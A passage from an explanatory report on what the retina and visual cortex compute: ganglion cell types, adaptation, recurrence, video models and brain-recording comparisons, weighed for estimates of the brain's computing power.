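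The retina also adapts to contrast, partly within a tenth of a second and partly over many seconds. It adapts to patterns too. After a period of looking at horizontal bars, it becomes less sensitive to horizontal patterns and more sensitive to vertical ones. Gollisch and Meister suggest that this happens because the terminals of bipolar cells that respond to the common pattern run low on transmitter, while the others recover.

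Adjusting sensitivity leaves a cell's basic task unchanged, but some cells in mice also change what they encode. Rivlin-Etzion and her co-authors describe several cases:

- In dim light, one type of large ON cell adds up all the light in the centre of its receptive field. When the light is about 200 times stronger, it behaves like a Y cell and responds to fine texture.
- The inhibitory surround of the same type switches on abruptly at a particular light level.
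- Some cells that respond only to brightening, or only to dimming, at one light level respond to both at another.
- Direction-selective cells can reverse their preferred direction after 40 seconds of watching a drifting pattern in bright light.

The last case may be an artefact. It occurred in retinas that experimenters had detached from the tissue behind them, which stops the rods from recovering, and nobody knows whether it happens in a living eye. The evidence for the third is stronger, because researchers also saw similar changes in the lateral geniculate nucleus of anaesthetised mice. We don't know whether other species share these effects. If they do, a test at one light level cannot establish that a machine does the retina's job.

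### Ganglion cells in primates

Much of this catalogue comes from studies of salamanders, rabbits and mice. Many vision scientists have assumed that in primates the cortex does this work instead, and for a long time this seemed to be confirmed by the fact that nobody could find direction-selective cells in a primate retina. *Visual properties of human retinal ganglion cells* reported none in human tissue, but noted that electrode-array recordings could easily miss such sparse cells.

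*Origins of direction selectivity in the primate retina* (Kim, Peterson and colleagues, 2022) reported a direction-selective type in macaques. It makes up only about 1.5% of ganglion cells in the peripheral retina, whereas four similar types make up about 12% in non-primate mammals. *An ON-type direction-selective ganglion cell in primate retina* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2023) reported another kind in macaques. In other mammals, cells of this kind drive the reflex eye movements that hold a moving scene steady. Blocking the transmitter GABA removed the cells' direction selectivity, which suggests that the circuit is much the same as in mice and rabbits. Gene expression data suggest that humans have a counterpart, which makes up just under 1% of ganglion cells.

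Estimates of the number of ganglion cell types in primates depend on the method. Kim, Peterson and colleagues sorted macaque cells by shape and found 19 types, which covered about 97% of the ganglion cells in the middle periphery of the retina. Five well-known types account for about 80% of the macaque cells: ON and OFF midget cells, which have small receptive fields; ON and OFF parasol cells, which have larger ones and respond more briefly; and small bistratified cells, which compare blue light with yellow. Mice have more than 40 types. Sorting by electrical response gives a higher count in primates. *Functional diversity in the output of the primate retina* (2024) distinguished 18–27 types besides those five. Many had irregular receptive fields that nobody had reported in any species, and recordings from human retinas looked similar.

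The rarer types also respond differently to natural images. Kling, Brackbill and colleagues (2025), in *Cell-type specific repertoire of responses to natural scenes*, recorded 936 macaque ganglion cells of 12 types while flashing 10,000 greyscale photographs for a tenth of a second each. The slowest responses of one type peaked before the fastest responses of another. Because the photographs had no motion or colour, the experiment probably understates the differences between types. The researchers estimate that the less-studied types supply about a third of the fibres in the optic nerve.

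The fovea, the small central patch of the retina that people use for reading, is much more uniform. Kim, Packer and colleagues (2025), in *Connectome of a human foveal retina*, mapped the wiring of a piece of human fovea and found that 536 of its 599 ganglion cells were midget cells. Midget, parasol and small bistratified cells together made up over 95%. A midget cell in the fovea gets most of its input from one bipolar cell, which gets its input from a single cone, the type of photoreceptor that works in daylight. The narrow description therefore fits the fovea best, because this wiring allows almost none of the pooling and rectification that the more elaborate circuits depend on.

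This isn't a general rule about small receptive fields. The smallest ganglion cells in a mouse are object-motion cells.

### How much is left to discover

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Markus Meister, September 24, 2019* (2019), Meister told Carlsmith he thought that the retina's computations were fairly well understood and that the core framework was in place. Compact models that treat each neuron as a single point could account for about 80% of the variance in the retina's response to natural scenes. He also said specialists generally agree that they could compute spike trains that would let a blind person see, if an implant could connect to the optic nerve's fibres one by one.

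The vision scientist Sara Patterson told PsyPost, in *Scientists identify mysterious retinal cells that could alter our understanding*, that humans have more than 20 types of ganglion cell but that models of human vision rest on only three. She thinks implants could work better if researchers knew what all the types do. Researchers don't fully understand even the familiar types, such as parasol cells. Marshak, Bordt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Synaptic Inputs to OFF Parasol Ganglion Cells in Macaque Retina* that amacrine cells provide most of the input to parasol cells, yet researchers know less about amacrine cells than about bipolar cells.

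Meister's published work supports both views. In 2010, he and Gollisch wrote that the variety of cells suggests "much function left to be discovered". His later optimism is mostly about the building blocks, such as filters, rectifying synapses and inhibition. The direction-selective cells since found in macaques fit that optimism well, because they seem to use a familiar circuit. But the list of what these building blocks compute is clearly incomplete, at least in primates.

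Standard tests made the missing functions harder to notice. Researchers often probe ganglion cells with random flicker, which never contains a patch moving against its background, so object-motion cells look like ordinary centre-surround cells. A model could predict their responses to flicker very well and still miss their function. The 80% figure is more reassuring because it refers to natural scenes, but the average could still be high if predictions for rare cells were poor.

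The gap looks smaller if one counts fibres rather than types, because most fibres come from a few well-studied types, while most types are poorly understood. Gollisch and Meister warn against dismissing the rare types. Midget cells are numerous simply because it takes many small receptive fields to cover the retina, and the newly discovered primate types together have more capacity than a cat's entire retina.

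### What a filter bank could imitate

With little computation, a program could imitate much of what midget cells in the fovea do at a steady light level by applying ON and OFF centre-surround filters at every point of each video frame. It would not need to keep anything from earlier frames. Several other retinal functions need little more than rectification and a record of the last fraction of a second. The rest need a longer memory or information from far outside the receptive field.

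| Function | Memory needed | Part of the image needed |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | Almost none | Receptive field |
| Texture motion, direction, approach | Fraction of a second | Receptive field |
| Timing of the first spikes | Fraction of a second | Receptive field |
| Anticipating a moving object | Fraction of a second, with changing sensitivity | Receptive field |
| Object motion | Fraction of a second | Wide surrounding region |
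| Suppression during saccades | Fraction of a second | Most of the image |
| Omitted flash | Several flashes | Receptive field |
| Contrast and pattern adaptation | Up to many seconds | Receptive field and its neighbourhood |
| Light adaptation | Seconds to many minutes | Mostly local |

A function that needs memory or wide context may still take little computing. For example, a program could compute the motion of the background once and use the result for many object-motion cells. Meister said that a model with three variables gets light adaptation about 80% right, and he expected ordinary image processing to take more computing than adaptation. Pattern adaptation may need more memory. If Gollisch and Meister are right about its cause, a faithful model would have to track the recent activity of each of the 10 to 100 bipolar terminals that excite a typical ganglion cell.

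## What visual cortex does besides recognising objects

Estimates based on the visual cortex usually compare it with a network that names the object in a photograph. The closest human ability is core object recognition, which DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) define in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?* as telling a given object from all others after viewing it for less than 200 milliseconds. The object appears near the centre of gaze, and its position, size, angle and background can vary. The viewer gets no hint about what it will be or where it will appear. The label can be as specific as a particular person's face or as general as "car".

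The time limit comes from behaviour. Monkeys can respond to a picture in about 250 milliseconds and people in about 350, including the time needed to make the response. People also hold their gaze still for only 200–500 milliseconds between eye movements, so they have to identify most things at about this speed.

DiCarlo and colleagues isolated this ability because they could define it exactly and test it in the laboratory, and because it still includes what they consider the hard part of recognition. Almost every glimpse of a cup casts a new pattern on the retina, so a machine can't recognise the cup by storing one pattern and looking it up. The visual system has to treat all of the cup's patterns as equivalent without confusing any of them with a bowl's.

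They describe the solution as untangling. Suppose two neighbouring cells signal 1 for light and 0 for dark, and a third cell has to tell an edge from an even patch. The possible edges are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the possible patches are (0, 0) and (1, 1). If the third cell weights its inputs by a and b, the edges score a and b while the patches score 0 and a + b. Both pairs have the same total, so the two edges can't both score higher than the two patches. Adding a cell that fires only when the first two both signal light solves the problem. The third cell can then add the first two signals and subtract twice the extra one, which gives 1 for either edge and 0 for either patch.

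In this account, each area of the ventral stream does some untangling, and by IT a weighted sum of the neurons' activity is enough to pick out cars, for example. The cortex only puts what the retina sent into a more usable format, without adding information about the image. Describing what else the visual cortex does therefore partly means listing what else it makes easy to read out.

DiCarlo and colleagues set aside tracking objects, separating them from their surroundings, avoiding obstacles and grasping things. *Beyond core object recognition* (2019) also excludes some object recognition from core recognition, namely of objects that are partly hidden or crowded together, because recognising them seems to need more than a single pass of signals through the visual areas.

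### Position, size and pose

Recordings from macaques suggest that IT keeps information about an object's position and size, even though recognition has to work wherever the object appears. Researchers showed the animals 5,760 images of 64 objects, from chairs to faces, with the object's position, size and pose chosen at random in each image and an unrelated photograph behind it. They then estimated each property from a weighted sum of the neurons' responses. The estimates were more accurate from IT than from the earlier area V4 for every property they measured, including position, which people often think of as a low-level feature.

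*Shape Similarity, Better than Semantic Membership* (2013) found that groups of IT neurons in monkeys also represent overall brightness, area and aspect ratio. *Re-emergence of orientation coding in primate IT cortex and deep networks* (2026) measured macaque brain activity in voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a scanner can distinguish. It found that the orientation of a line, the feature most associated with V1, could be decoded with varying accuracy from V1 all the way to IT, at the end of the stream. The IT voxels that responded to orientation were not selective for complex objects.

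These findings complicate the traditional sequence of edges, then curves, then objects. They don't prove that the animal uses the information, because an experimenter can decode a property that no other part of the brain uses. But a machine that outputs only the word "chair" provides much less information than can be decoded from inferior temporal cortex (IT).

### Figures, surfaces and filled gaps

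The visual system has to work out where an object ends before anyone can grasp or avoid it. Some neurons in the early visual areas of monkeys respond more to an edge when the object it belongs to lies on one side than on the other, even if the image inside their receptive field is identical. Neuroscientists call this border ownership. These neurons must be getting information from outside their receptive fields.

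Apparent depth also affects activity, even in V1. Two balls whose images on the retina are the same size look different in size if one appears to be at the far end of a corridor. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Won Mok Shim, August 7, 2019* (2019), Shim, a neuroscientist, says that V1's activity in such illusions reflects the perceived size. Filtering the retinal image alone can't explain this.

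Shim and her collaborators also found V1 activity for something that was never in the image. They used a striped pattern that people perceive as rotating, although its intermediate angles never appear on the screen. Using functional MRI, which tracks blood flow as a sign of neural activity, they could reconstruct the missing angle from V1 activity. Carlsmith notes in his report for Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) that simple image classifiers don't fill in missing content this way.

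One explanation is predictive coding, in which later areas send V1 a prediction, V1 compares it with the input from the eye, and only the difference travels onward. Shim thinks the idea has some support but the evidence isn't completely clear. The wiring is at least compatible with it, because V1 receives many connections from areas such as V2 and sends more fibres back to the lateral geniculate nucleus than it receives from it.

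In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Kate Storrs, June 11, 2020* (2020), the vision scientist Kate Storrs describes the core of vision as understanding a three-dimensional space of objects that one can move through, including their materials, depth and possible uses. She guesses that the brain recognises objects only by building on that understanding. If she is right, an image classifier takes a shortcut that skips most of what vision involves. She also notes that much of the apparent richness of human vision is an illusion. People don't see sharply or in colour at the edge of their visual field, so the brain may be taking shortcuts too.

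### Seeing for action

A second chain of areas, the dorsal stream, runs from V1 towards the parietal cortex, near the top of the brain. It includes the motion-sensitive area V5. DiCarlo and colleagues cite studies that link this stream to guiding the eyes, directing attention towards objects and shaping the hand to pick something up.

Konrad Kording, the neuroscientist who co-wrote the study of the 6502 chip, considers questions of this kind central to vision. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019* (2019), he told Carlsmith that vision has to identify objects and also judge, for example, whether one can grasp a water bottle or hold it in a particular place. There are a vast number of such questions, and which ones matter depends on what the rest of the brain needs. Kording doubts that anyone can define the whole set in advance,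 and thinks the only way to discover it is to build a system that learns all the relevant pieces.

The division between a stream for naming and a stream for acting is only approximate. *Temporal asymmetries and interactions between dorsal and ventral visual pathways* (2023) reanalysed EEG recordings from people looking at tools, other objects, insects and birds. Category information appeared earlier in the dorsal stream than in the ventral stream, and dorsal activity helped to predict later ventral activity. Scalp electrodes locate activity only roughly, so this is weaker evidence than recordings from inside the brain would be.

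The dorsal stream is also active when primates navigate. *Organizing space through saccades and fixations* (2024) reports that navigating a virtual maze engaged more neurons in the parietal cortex than in the hippocampus, a region known for cells that fire when an animal is in particular places. But the parietal neurons fired in similar patterns in similar stretches of the maze, so they were probably responding to eye movements, turns or the flow of the scene rather than to location.

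### Changing with the task and with experience

Most image classifiers compute the same features from a picture whatever the user wants to know. Shim told Carlsmith that the human visual system extracts different information from the same image depending on the goal, such as finding a particular object or reading a stranger's gestures. *Neural representations of visual categories are dynamically tailored to the discrimination required* (2025) found that when people sorted objects at different levels of abstraction, the brain's representation of the categories changed accordingly. Core object recognition excludes much of this goal-dependent processing by design, because the viewer doesn't know in advance what to look for.

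The visual cortex also keeps learning, whereas a typical classifier's weights stay fixed after training. DiCarlo and colleagues describe evidence that the ventral stream learns from when images appear. Images seen close together in time usually come from the same object, so the brain can learn to treat them as equivalent without being told what the object is.

Accounting for learning could change an estimate of the brain's computing power a lot or very little. Kording thinks learning takes about as much computation as processing does, which would only double the total. He draws an analogy with artificial networks, where passing corrections backwards takes roughly as much computation as running the network forwards. But he also considers it possible that learning is the main challenge and that most of the brain's computation goes into constantly updating itself. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions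 with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020* (2020), Marblestone, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, raised the similar possibility that the brain needs so many neurons because it has to learn as it goes.

### Body movements in V1

Carlsmith also cites an experiment in which activity in mouse V1 reflected what the animal was doing with its body. Unlike the jobs listed so far, this is not something people would recognise as seeing.

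Researchers recorded about 11,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex of mice that were free to run on a floating ball, often in complete darkness. A camera filmed each mouse's face. Running speed, pupil size and whisker movements together predicted 11% of the variance in the neurons' spontaneous activity. A 16-dimensional description of the face's movements predicted 21%, which was nearly a third of the variance that followed any reliable pattern.

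The movement signal continued when the researchers showed the mice photographs. The same neurons carried information about both the picture and the movement, but almost entirely in different combinations. Suppose a picture raises the firing of two neurons by 10 each, while running raises the first by 2 and lowers the second by 2. When the picture is shown, the changes add up to 20 whether or not the mouse runs. The difference between them is 4 when the mouse runs and 0 when it doesn't, whether or not the picture is shown. Another part of the brain could therefore read either signal without interference from the other, but an estimator couldn't assign one neuron to vision and the other to movement.

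It is unclear whether the movement signal contributes to vision. The same experimenters found similar signals across the forebrain, so V1 may simply receive a signal that the brain sends everywhere. *A Standardized Nonvisual Behavioral Event Is Broadcasted Homogeneously across Cortical Visual Areas* (2022) supports this interpretation. In mice passively watching a screen, 47% of the recorded neurons in the visual cortex were active when the mice fidgeted. These neurons were found in every area and layer examined, and fidgeting didn't alter their visual responses.

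Sounds also trigger activity in mouse V1, but this is weaker evidence that V1 processes sound than it seems. In *Behavioral origin of sound-evoked activity in mouse visual cortex*, Bimbard, Sit and colleagues (2023) showed that they could predict this activity precisely from small body movements that the sounds provoked. The activity didn't depend on connections from the auditory cortex, and it was very simple compared with the code that V1 uses for images.

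Movement signals also seem to be much weaker in primates, which matters because the estimates are about human brains. Talluri, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *Activity in primate visual cortex is minimally driven by spontaneous movements*, looked for the mouse effect in macaques and found little of it. Li, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Active gaze behavior organizes V1 activity in freely-moving marmosets*, recorded from V1 while these small monkeys moved about wearing eye-trackers. V1 activity followed the rhythm of the animals' gaze, but most of this effect disappeared when there was nothing to see. Shifting gaze changes the image on the retina, so movement can affect V1 through ordinary visual input. A machine that receives the same moving image wouldn't need a separate movement signal to reproduce that part of the effect.

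### Position signals in V1

Mouse V1 also responds differently to the same sight depending on where the mouse is. *Spatial modulation of visual responses arises in cortex with active navigation* (Diamanti, Reddy and colleagues, 2021) extended the same laboratory's earlier discovery of this effect. Mice with their heads held still ran on a treadmill through a virtual corridor whose walls showed a grating, a plaid, then the same grating and plaid again. The second half of the sequence looked just like the first, 40 centimetres further on, so a purely visual neuron should have responded equally in both halves.

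Many neurons responded more strongly in one half than in the other. The researchers scored each neuron by the difference between its two responses divided by their sum, so a neuron that fired three times as strongly in one half as in the other scored (3 − 1) ÷ (3 + 1) = 0.5. In V1, 44% of neurons scored above 0.5, compared with only 4% of the incoming fibres from the lateral geniculate nucleus, so the effect seems to arise in the cortex. Running speed, rewards, pupil size and eye position couldn't explain the effect.

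The 44% is a share of the 2,992 neurons that responded reliably within the matching stretches. The researchers recorded 16,238 neurons in V1, so about 8% of them showed an effect this strong.

The effect depended on what the mice had learned and on what they were doing. In two mice followed from their first day in the corridor, the median score rose from 0.24 to 0.45 by the fifth day. When the researchers replayed the video to mice that were standing still, the median fell from 0.38 to 0.18. It dropped only slightly if the mice ran during the replay but had no control over it.

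*Mouse Visual Cortex Is Modulated by Distance Traveled and by Theta Oscillations* (2020) also links V1 activity to how far a mouse has run. Haggerty and Ji (2015), in *Activities of visual cortical and hippocampal neurons co-fluctuate in freely moving rats*, found V1 neurons that fired at specific points on a real track, slightly before hippocampal cells that fired at overlapping locations. This order makes it hard to tell which region informs the other, because V1 may be passing on visual landmarks as well as receiving an estimate of position.

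Nothing comparable has been established for human V1. The parietal neurons that responded alike in similar parts of a maze are a reason for caution, although they are in a different region.

### Whether each area has its own job

The functional method works best if each brain area has a particular job, because a machine that does the job then stands in for the area. Kording told Carlsmith that the view that each area has a particular job is dying. He had always found it suspicious, because people know so much about so many kinds of things, and areas with simple jobs leave it unclear where all that information comes from. He also thinks the recordings contradict it, because researchers who look for a signal that matters to an animal tend to find it all over the brain. Rewards, for example, explain more of the variance in the primary motor cortex than movement does.

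He is unimpressed that simple models describe about 30% of the variance in V1, because someone could describe half of the variance in a computer's transistors just by noticing that its owner switches it off at night. Some neurons that researchers take for edge detectors might stay silent until a certain feature appears and then carry out some other analysis. Storrs says that 20–30% of V1 neurons don't appear to respond to visual input at all.

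Kording explained the movement signals on a podcast by Numenta, a company that builds AI based on theories of the cortex. He said that animals have brains so that they can move better, and that this applies to the visual areas too. Marblestone doesn't think it's obvious that the visual cortex detects objects. He suggests it might instead be using all the senses to learn how the world changes from one moment to the next, in order to predict future inputs and rewards.

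However, most of the evidence that function is spread across areas comes from detecting signals in them, whereas damage and stimulation show what an area contributes. Damage to IT can leave an animal able to see but unable to distinguish complex objects. Briefly disrupting part of the human ventral stream with magnetic pulses can impair the ability to tell faces apart, and artificially activating IT neurons in monkeys biases what the animals report seeing. These effects would be surprising if every area did a bit of everything. But DiCarlo and colleagues acknowledge that the deficits after IT damage are not always severe and that some experiments found none, possibly because the animals could solve those tasks in another way.

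Kording accepts that some specialisation exists. Sound explains more of the variance in the auditory cortex than in the visual cortex. He objects to the idea that the specialisation is simple, and the position and orientation signals in IT support his objection, as does the category information in the dorsal stream. The movement signals in mice are weaker support than they first appeared, since they are much smaller in primates. For an estimate of the human brain, the visual cortex's many visual jobs are a more serious problem than its non-visual ones.

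### One set of features for many jobs

Visual cortex could do many jobs with little extra computation, because the same features might serve most of them. If a network has already computed 1,000 useful features of an image, it can estimate one more property with a weighted sum, which takes about 1,000 multiplications and as many additions. That is a tiny fraction of the roughly one billion operations EfficientNet-B2 needs to process an image.

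The macaque study of position, size and pose also tested this idea. The researchers trained a network only to categorise photographs and found that they could still read the other properties from its last hidden layer. As in the brain, later stages supported better estimates than earlier ones. *Re-emergence of orientation coding* found a further parallel in the top layers of deep networks, which also contain units that respond to orientation but not to complex objects.

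Networks can acquire such features without any labels. Meta's DINOv3, released in 2025, learned from about 1.7 billion unlabelled images. Its developers then kept the network fixed and added smaller modules that used the same features to classify pictures, outline objects and estimate depth. This resembles Storrs's description of human vision, in which a person recognises a chair as a chair but also notices countless details that distinguish it from other chairs, and can later sort chairs in whatever way matters.

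Storrs nevertheless doubts that training a network to name objects is enough. She attributes the fragility of such networks to the training task, which doesn't force them to develop a representation as robust as the brain's. She expects that models comparable to the visual system would have to be more powerful and perform a wider range of tasks. The success with position and pose doesn't show that naming objects is enough, because those properties all describe a single object in a still picture. It is much less clear that a classifier's features could be used to predict whether a shelf will hold a bottle.

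Sharing features also works better for some items on the list than for others. Position, pose, depth and the outlines of objects are properties of one image, so a network can plausibly extract them from one set of features. Filling in a missing stage of a rotation requires information from more than one moment. Adjusting to a new goal means changing the features or choosing among them, and learning means changing the network. A weighted sum added to the end of a fixed classifier can't do any of these last three, however good the classifier's features are.

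## Recurrence, response timing and continuous video

Researchers call an ordinary image classifier feedforward because signals pass through it once, from input to output. In a recurrent network, some signals loop back, so a unit's activity depends partly on the network's activity a moment earlier and can keep changing while the picture stays the same.

The wiring of the visual cortex is recurrent. According to *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, every feedforward connection in the ventral stream has at least one connection of another kind alongside it. The responses of IT neurons also change even when the image stays the same, as *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream* points out.

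It is less obvious that any of this matters for recognising an object at a glance. *Beyond core object recognition* describes that ability as largely the product of a single forward sweep, and experimenters can decode an object's identity from the first responses in IT. If the forward sweep is enough, a feedforward classifier omits nothing its task requires.

### Pictures that take the cortex longer

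Kar et al. (2019) set out to disprove that view in *Evidence that recurrent circuits are critical*. They looked for pictures that are easy for monkeys but hard for a feedforward network, because they expected these to be the ones for which the brain needs recurrent circuits.

The researchers used 1,320 pictures of ten kinds of object, such as bears, chairs and planes. Most were computer-generated objects on unrelated backgrounds, and 200 were photographs. Each picture appeared for 100 milliseconds. After a blank screen of the same length, two monkeys chose between two objects by looking at one of them. The researchers gave the same choices to AlexNet, an eight-layer classifier, by training a simple decoder on its second-to-last layer.

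The researchers scored each picture with d′, which measures how well an observer tells one thing from another. An observer who guesses scores 0. One who calls 84% of the bears "bear", and also 16% of the other objects, scores about 2. A picture counted as a challenge image if the monkeys beat AlexNet by at least 1.5, and as a control image if the two scores were within 0.4 of each other. The researchers found 266 challenge images and 149 control images, and couldn't see any property that separated the two groups. Monkeys took about 12 milliseconds longer to respond to the challenge images, and people about 25 milliseconds longer.

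Electrodes at 424 sites in IT recorded the monkeys' neural activity. For every 10-millisecond slice, the researchers trained weighted sums of this activity to identify the object, and noted when the sums became as accurate as the monkeys' choices. The median time was 115 milliseconds after a control image appeared and 145 milliseconds after a challenge image appeared.

The 30-millisecond delay doesn't seem to come from slow input, because IT started responding to both groups at the same time. It doesn't come from simple differences in brightness or contrast either, since a delay of about 24 milliseconds remained when the researchers equalised them. The delay also appeared when the monkeys only looked at the pictures, and in two other monkeys that had never learned the task.

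Signals take roughly 10–15 milliseconds to pass from one stage of the ventral stream to the next, so the delay leaves time for at least two more stages of processing. The extra signals might circulate within IT, return from earlier areas such as V4, or arrive from the prefrontal cortex. The experiment didn't switch off any of these circuits, so it can't show which were involved. The closest it came to an intervention was showing a scrambled picture straight after the image, which is thought to disrupt recurrent processing but spare the first sweep. When the scrambled picture came after 67 milliseconds, the monkeys' scores were 0.81 lower on challenge images than on control images, but there was no difference when it came after 267 milliseconds.

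Kar et al. also found that AlexNet's features predicted 44% of the explainable (repeatable) variance in IT neurons' responses at 90–110 milliseconds, but less than 20% at 150–200 milliseconds. The method may account for part of this drop. For each time slice, the researchers used only images whose identity could not be decoded from IT activity any earlier, so the later slices relied more heavily on images chosen because AlexNet failed on them.

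Networks with more than 20 layers predicted the late responses about six percentage points better than the eight-layer ones. So did CORnet, a small recurrent network. Its first passes fitted the early responses best and its later passes fitted the late ones best.

### Human recordings and reaction times

There are signs of recurrence in people too. In *Recurrence is required to capture the representational dynamics*, Kietzmann, Spoerer and colleagues (2019) recorded 15 people looking at 92 pictures, using magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields millisecond by millisecond. For each brain area and moment, the researchers calculated how much the responses to each pair of pictures differed.

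The distinction between living and non-living things appeared in the wrong order for a forward sweep. It peaked in the high-level areas at about 160 milliseconds and vanished by about 200. At about 260, it peaked in an intermediate area and returned more weakly in the high-level areas.

The researchers then trained networks to reproduce these changes. Some were recurrent, with sideways and backward connections. Others were feedforward, except that each unit could build up its activity gradually, and had about as many adjustable weights. On new pictures, the recurrent networks tracked the average difference between responses in the high-level areas with a correlation of 0.97, compared with 0.47 for the feedforward networks. The gap was much smaller in the earliest areas, where the correlations were 0.95 and 0.83. Since both kinds of network learned from brain recordings, the comparison measures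 how well each can imitate the brain's responses. A network trained only to recognise objects might not develop the same timing.

*Ultra-Rapid serial visual presentation reveals dynamics of feedforward and feedback processes* found that in very fast picture sequences, information about a picture's category emerged later the less time people had to view it. A fixed forward pass would take the same time however briefly the picture appeared.

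Recurrent networks can also take longer over harder pictures. Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020), in *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*, built networks that produce a probability for each category after every step and stop once the entropy of those probabilities falls below a threshold. Entropy is high when the probabilities are spread out, so lower entropy means greater confidence. With two categories, probabilities of 50% and 50% have an entropy of 1 bit, while 90% and 10% have about 0.47 bits. A network with a threshold of 0.5 bits would continue in the first case and stop in the second.

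They compared the number of steps with the reaction times of 20 people who sorted 96 pictures into animate and inanimate. For the feedforward networks, they used the layer at which confidence first passed the threshold. A recurrent network trained on a set of everyday categories predicted people's reaction times better than every feedforward network. The version trained on ImageNet beat most of the feedforward networks and tied with two. No network predicted a person's reaction times as well as the average of the other people's times did.

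Anyone who accepts this comparison needs to estimate the average computation per picture rather than a fixed amount. If half the pictures take two steps and half take eight, the average is five, so assuming eight for every picture would overstate the computation by 60%.

### Unrolling a recurrent network

Recurrence doesn't necessarily add to an estimate of computing power, because any recurrent network that runs for a fixed number of steps can be "unrolled", or rewritten as a deeper feedforward network.

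Suppose a unit receives a signal of 8 from the image and, at each step, adds half of its own previous activity. Starting from 0, its activity goes:

- 8 + 0.5 × 0 = 8
- 8 + 0.5 × 8 = 12
- 8 + 0.5 × 12 = 14

Three units in a row can do the same computation without a loop if each receives the image signal plus half the activity of the unit before it. The third unit also ends at 14. In both versions, each step takes two multiplications (the image signal by 1 and the previous activity by 0.5) and one addition. But the recurrent unit uses the same two weights at every step, while an ordinary feedforward network stores a separate pair for each layer.

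| Steps | Operations, recurrent | Operations, unrolled | Stored weights, recurrent | Stored weights, unrolled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9 | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 2 | 20 |
| 100 | 300 | 300 | 2 | 200 |

Spoerer and colleagues unrolled a full-sized recurrent network. The unrolled version performed the same number of operations but had 212.7 million weights instead of 28.9 million. Its layers didn't have to share weights, so it could learn something different at each step. It recognised objects more accurately than the recurrent network but was worse at predicting human reaction times.

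They also found that recurrent and feedforward networks reached about the same accuracy for the same average number of floating-point operations. Recurrence did save memory, and it let one network trade speed for accuracy.

Kar et al. suspect that very deep classifiers already approximate some of what the brain does through recurrence. The pictures those classifiers still got wrong took IT even longer, which suggests that the approximation is incomplete. But if a deep classifier names objects as well as people do, its operation count already includes the processing the task needed, and an estimator shouldn't add more operations for recurrence. The estimate is harder if the machine must match recorded responses, because its activity must also occur in the right order and at the right times.

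Unrolling works less well for a continuous stream, which has no fixed number of steps, because each new moment would add another layer. Engineers can avoid this by giving a feedforward network a window of recent frames, but the network may then repeat much of its computation. If the task depends on the last 30 frames, a recurrent network can update its state once per frame, whereas a feedforward network that starts afresh has to process all 30 frames each time a new one arrives. Storing intermediate results would avoid much of this repetition, but the network would then keep information from one frame to the next, much as a recurrent network does.

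This problem applies mostly to the cortex. According to Carlsmith's report for Coefficient Giving, the neuroscientist Stephen Baccus told him that the retina has some feedback but that a feedforward structure can largely approximate it.

### Video models and recordings from brains

A network trained on video receives several frames together, so it can in principle represent motion. This makes its input more like the cortex's, but so far the improvement in matching neural recordings is modest.

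Dunnhofer, Micheloni and Kar (2026), in *Better, But Not Sufficient*, recorded from 131 sites in the IT of two monkeys that watched 300-millisecond videos. Image networks, applied frame by frame, predicted early responses fairly well but did much worse on the activity that persisted at about 480–570 milliseconds, after the video had ended. Video networks did somewhat better in this late period. Recurrent networks did no better than feedforward ones, which is a reason to doubt that adding a few recurrent connections would close the gap.

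The researchers then replaced the objects in the videos with random pixels that moved as the objects had, so that no single frame contained anything recognisable. Decoders trained on the ordinary videos could still read the direction of motion from IT, but the same kind of decoder performed at chance with every network, including the video networks. The video networks had done well at this task when the objects were visible, so they seem to have tracked how an object's appearance changed, whereas IT also carries information about motion that doesn't depend on appearance.

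Video networks have less of an advantage in matching brain scans. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 networks with functional MRI scans of ten people watching three-second clips. V-JEPA 2, which Meta trained on many videos, matched the visual cortex best overall. But in most areas several other networks were effectively equivalent to the best one, and the top performers included versions of CLIP, which learned to match still pictures with text.

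This kind of comparison can't measure whether a network gets the timing right, so the result doesn't show that time hardly matters. The data contained a single response per clip for each point in the brain, and the researchers ran the image networks on separate frames and averaged the results. That average would be the same if the frames were in reverse order.

Bang, Chung and Kim (2026), in *Future Video Generation Better Aligns with the Human Visual Cortex*, used the same scans to look for prediction. They gave a video generator each three-second clip and had it produce the next second. Its features for the future frames predicted responses in the visual cortex much better than its encoding of the clip did. When they combined the two, the future features uniquely explained 22% of the variance that a perfect model could predict, the two sets jointly explained another 11%, and the encoding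 of the clip added nothing further.

That comparison is unfair, because the encoding of the clip was the generator's raw input, before any of its 40 layers had processed it. A fairer comparison is with a related network that reconstructed the clip itself from a noisy version. That network scored 0.301 and the future features scored 0.334, and the two were equal in the primary visual cortex. The future features also fitted best at the first step of generation, when the future frames were still almost pure noise, so they may partly reflect a deeper analysis of the clip. The result is therefore weak evidence that higher visual areas predict.

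Researchers know even less about how well networks match the dorsal stream. Image networks match the ventral stream clearly and the dorsal stream much less well, according to *Sparse components distinguish visual pathways & their alignment to neural networks* (2025). Until recently, the largest set of recordings from motion-sensitive neurons responding to natural video covered only 45 cells. In *STSBench* (2026), Trepka, Xia and colleagues released recordings from 2,244 neurons in the motion area V5 (also called MT) and its neighbour MST, made as macaques watched about 4,500 five-frame clips, each lasting 200 milliseconds. To test networks, they reduced each neuron's response to one average firing rate per clip, so a network could predict that rate perfectly without predicting when any spike occurred.

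### How many runs per second

An estimator also has to decide how often the network runs. Carlsmith uses ten runs a second to match the number of images people can recognise in that time. Moravec uses ten frames a second for the retina because at about that rate people stop seeing the frames as separate. He acknowledged that people can still see a light flicker at up to about 50 flashes a second. A machine would need at least two frames per flash to register both the light and the dark.

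Other choices are just as easy to defend. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* notes that the eyes typically jump every 200–250 milliseconds, so a machine that recognised one object per glance would need only four or five runs per second. At the other extreme, one of the retinal models that Carlsmith discusses predicts spikes in steps of 0.83 milliseconds.

| What sets the rate | Runs per second | Compared with ten a second |
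|---|---|---|
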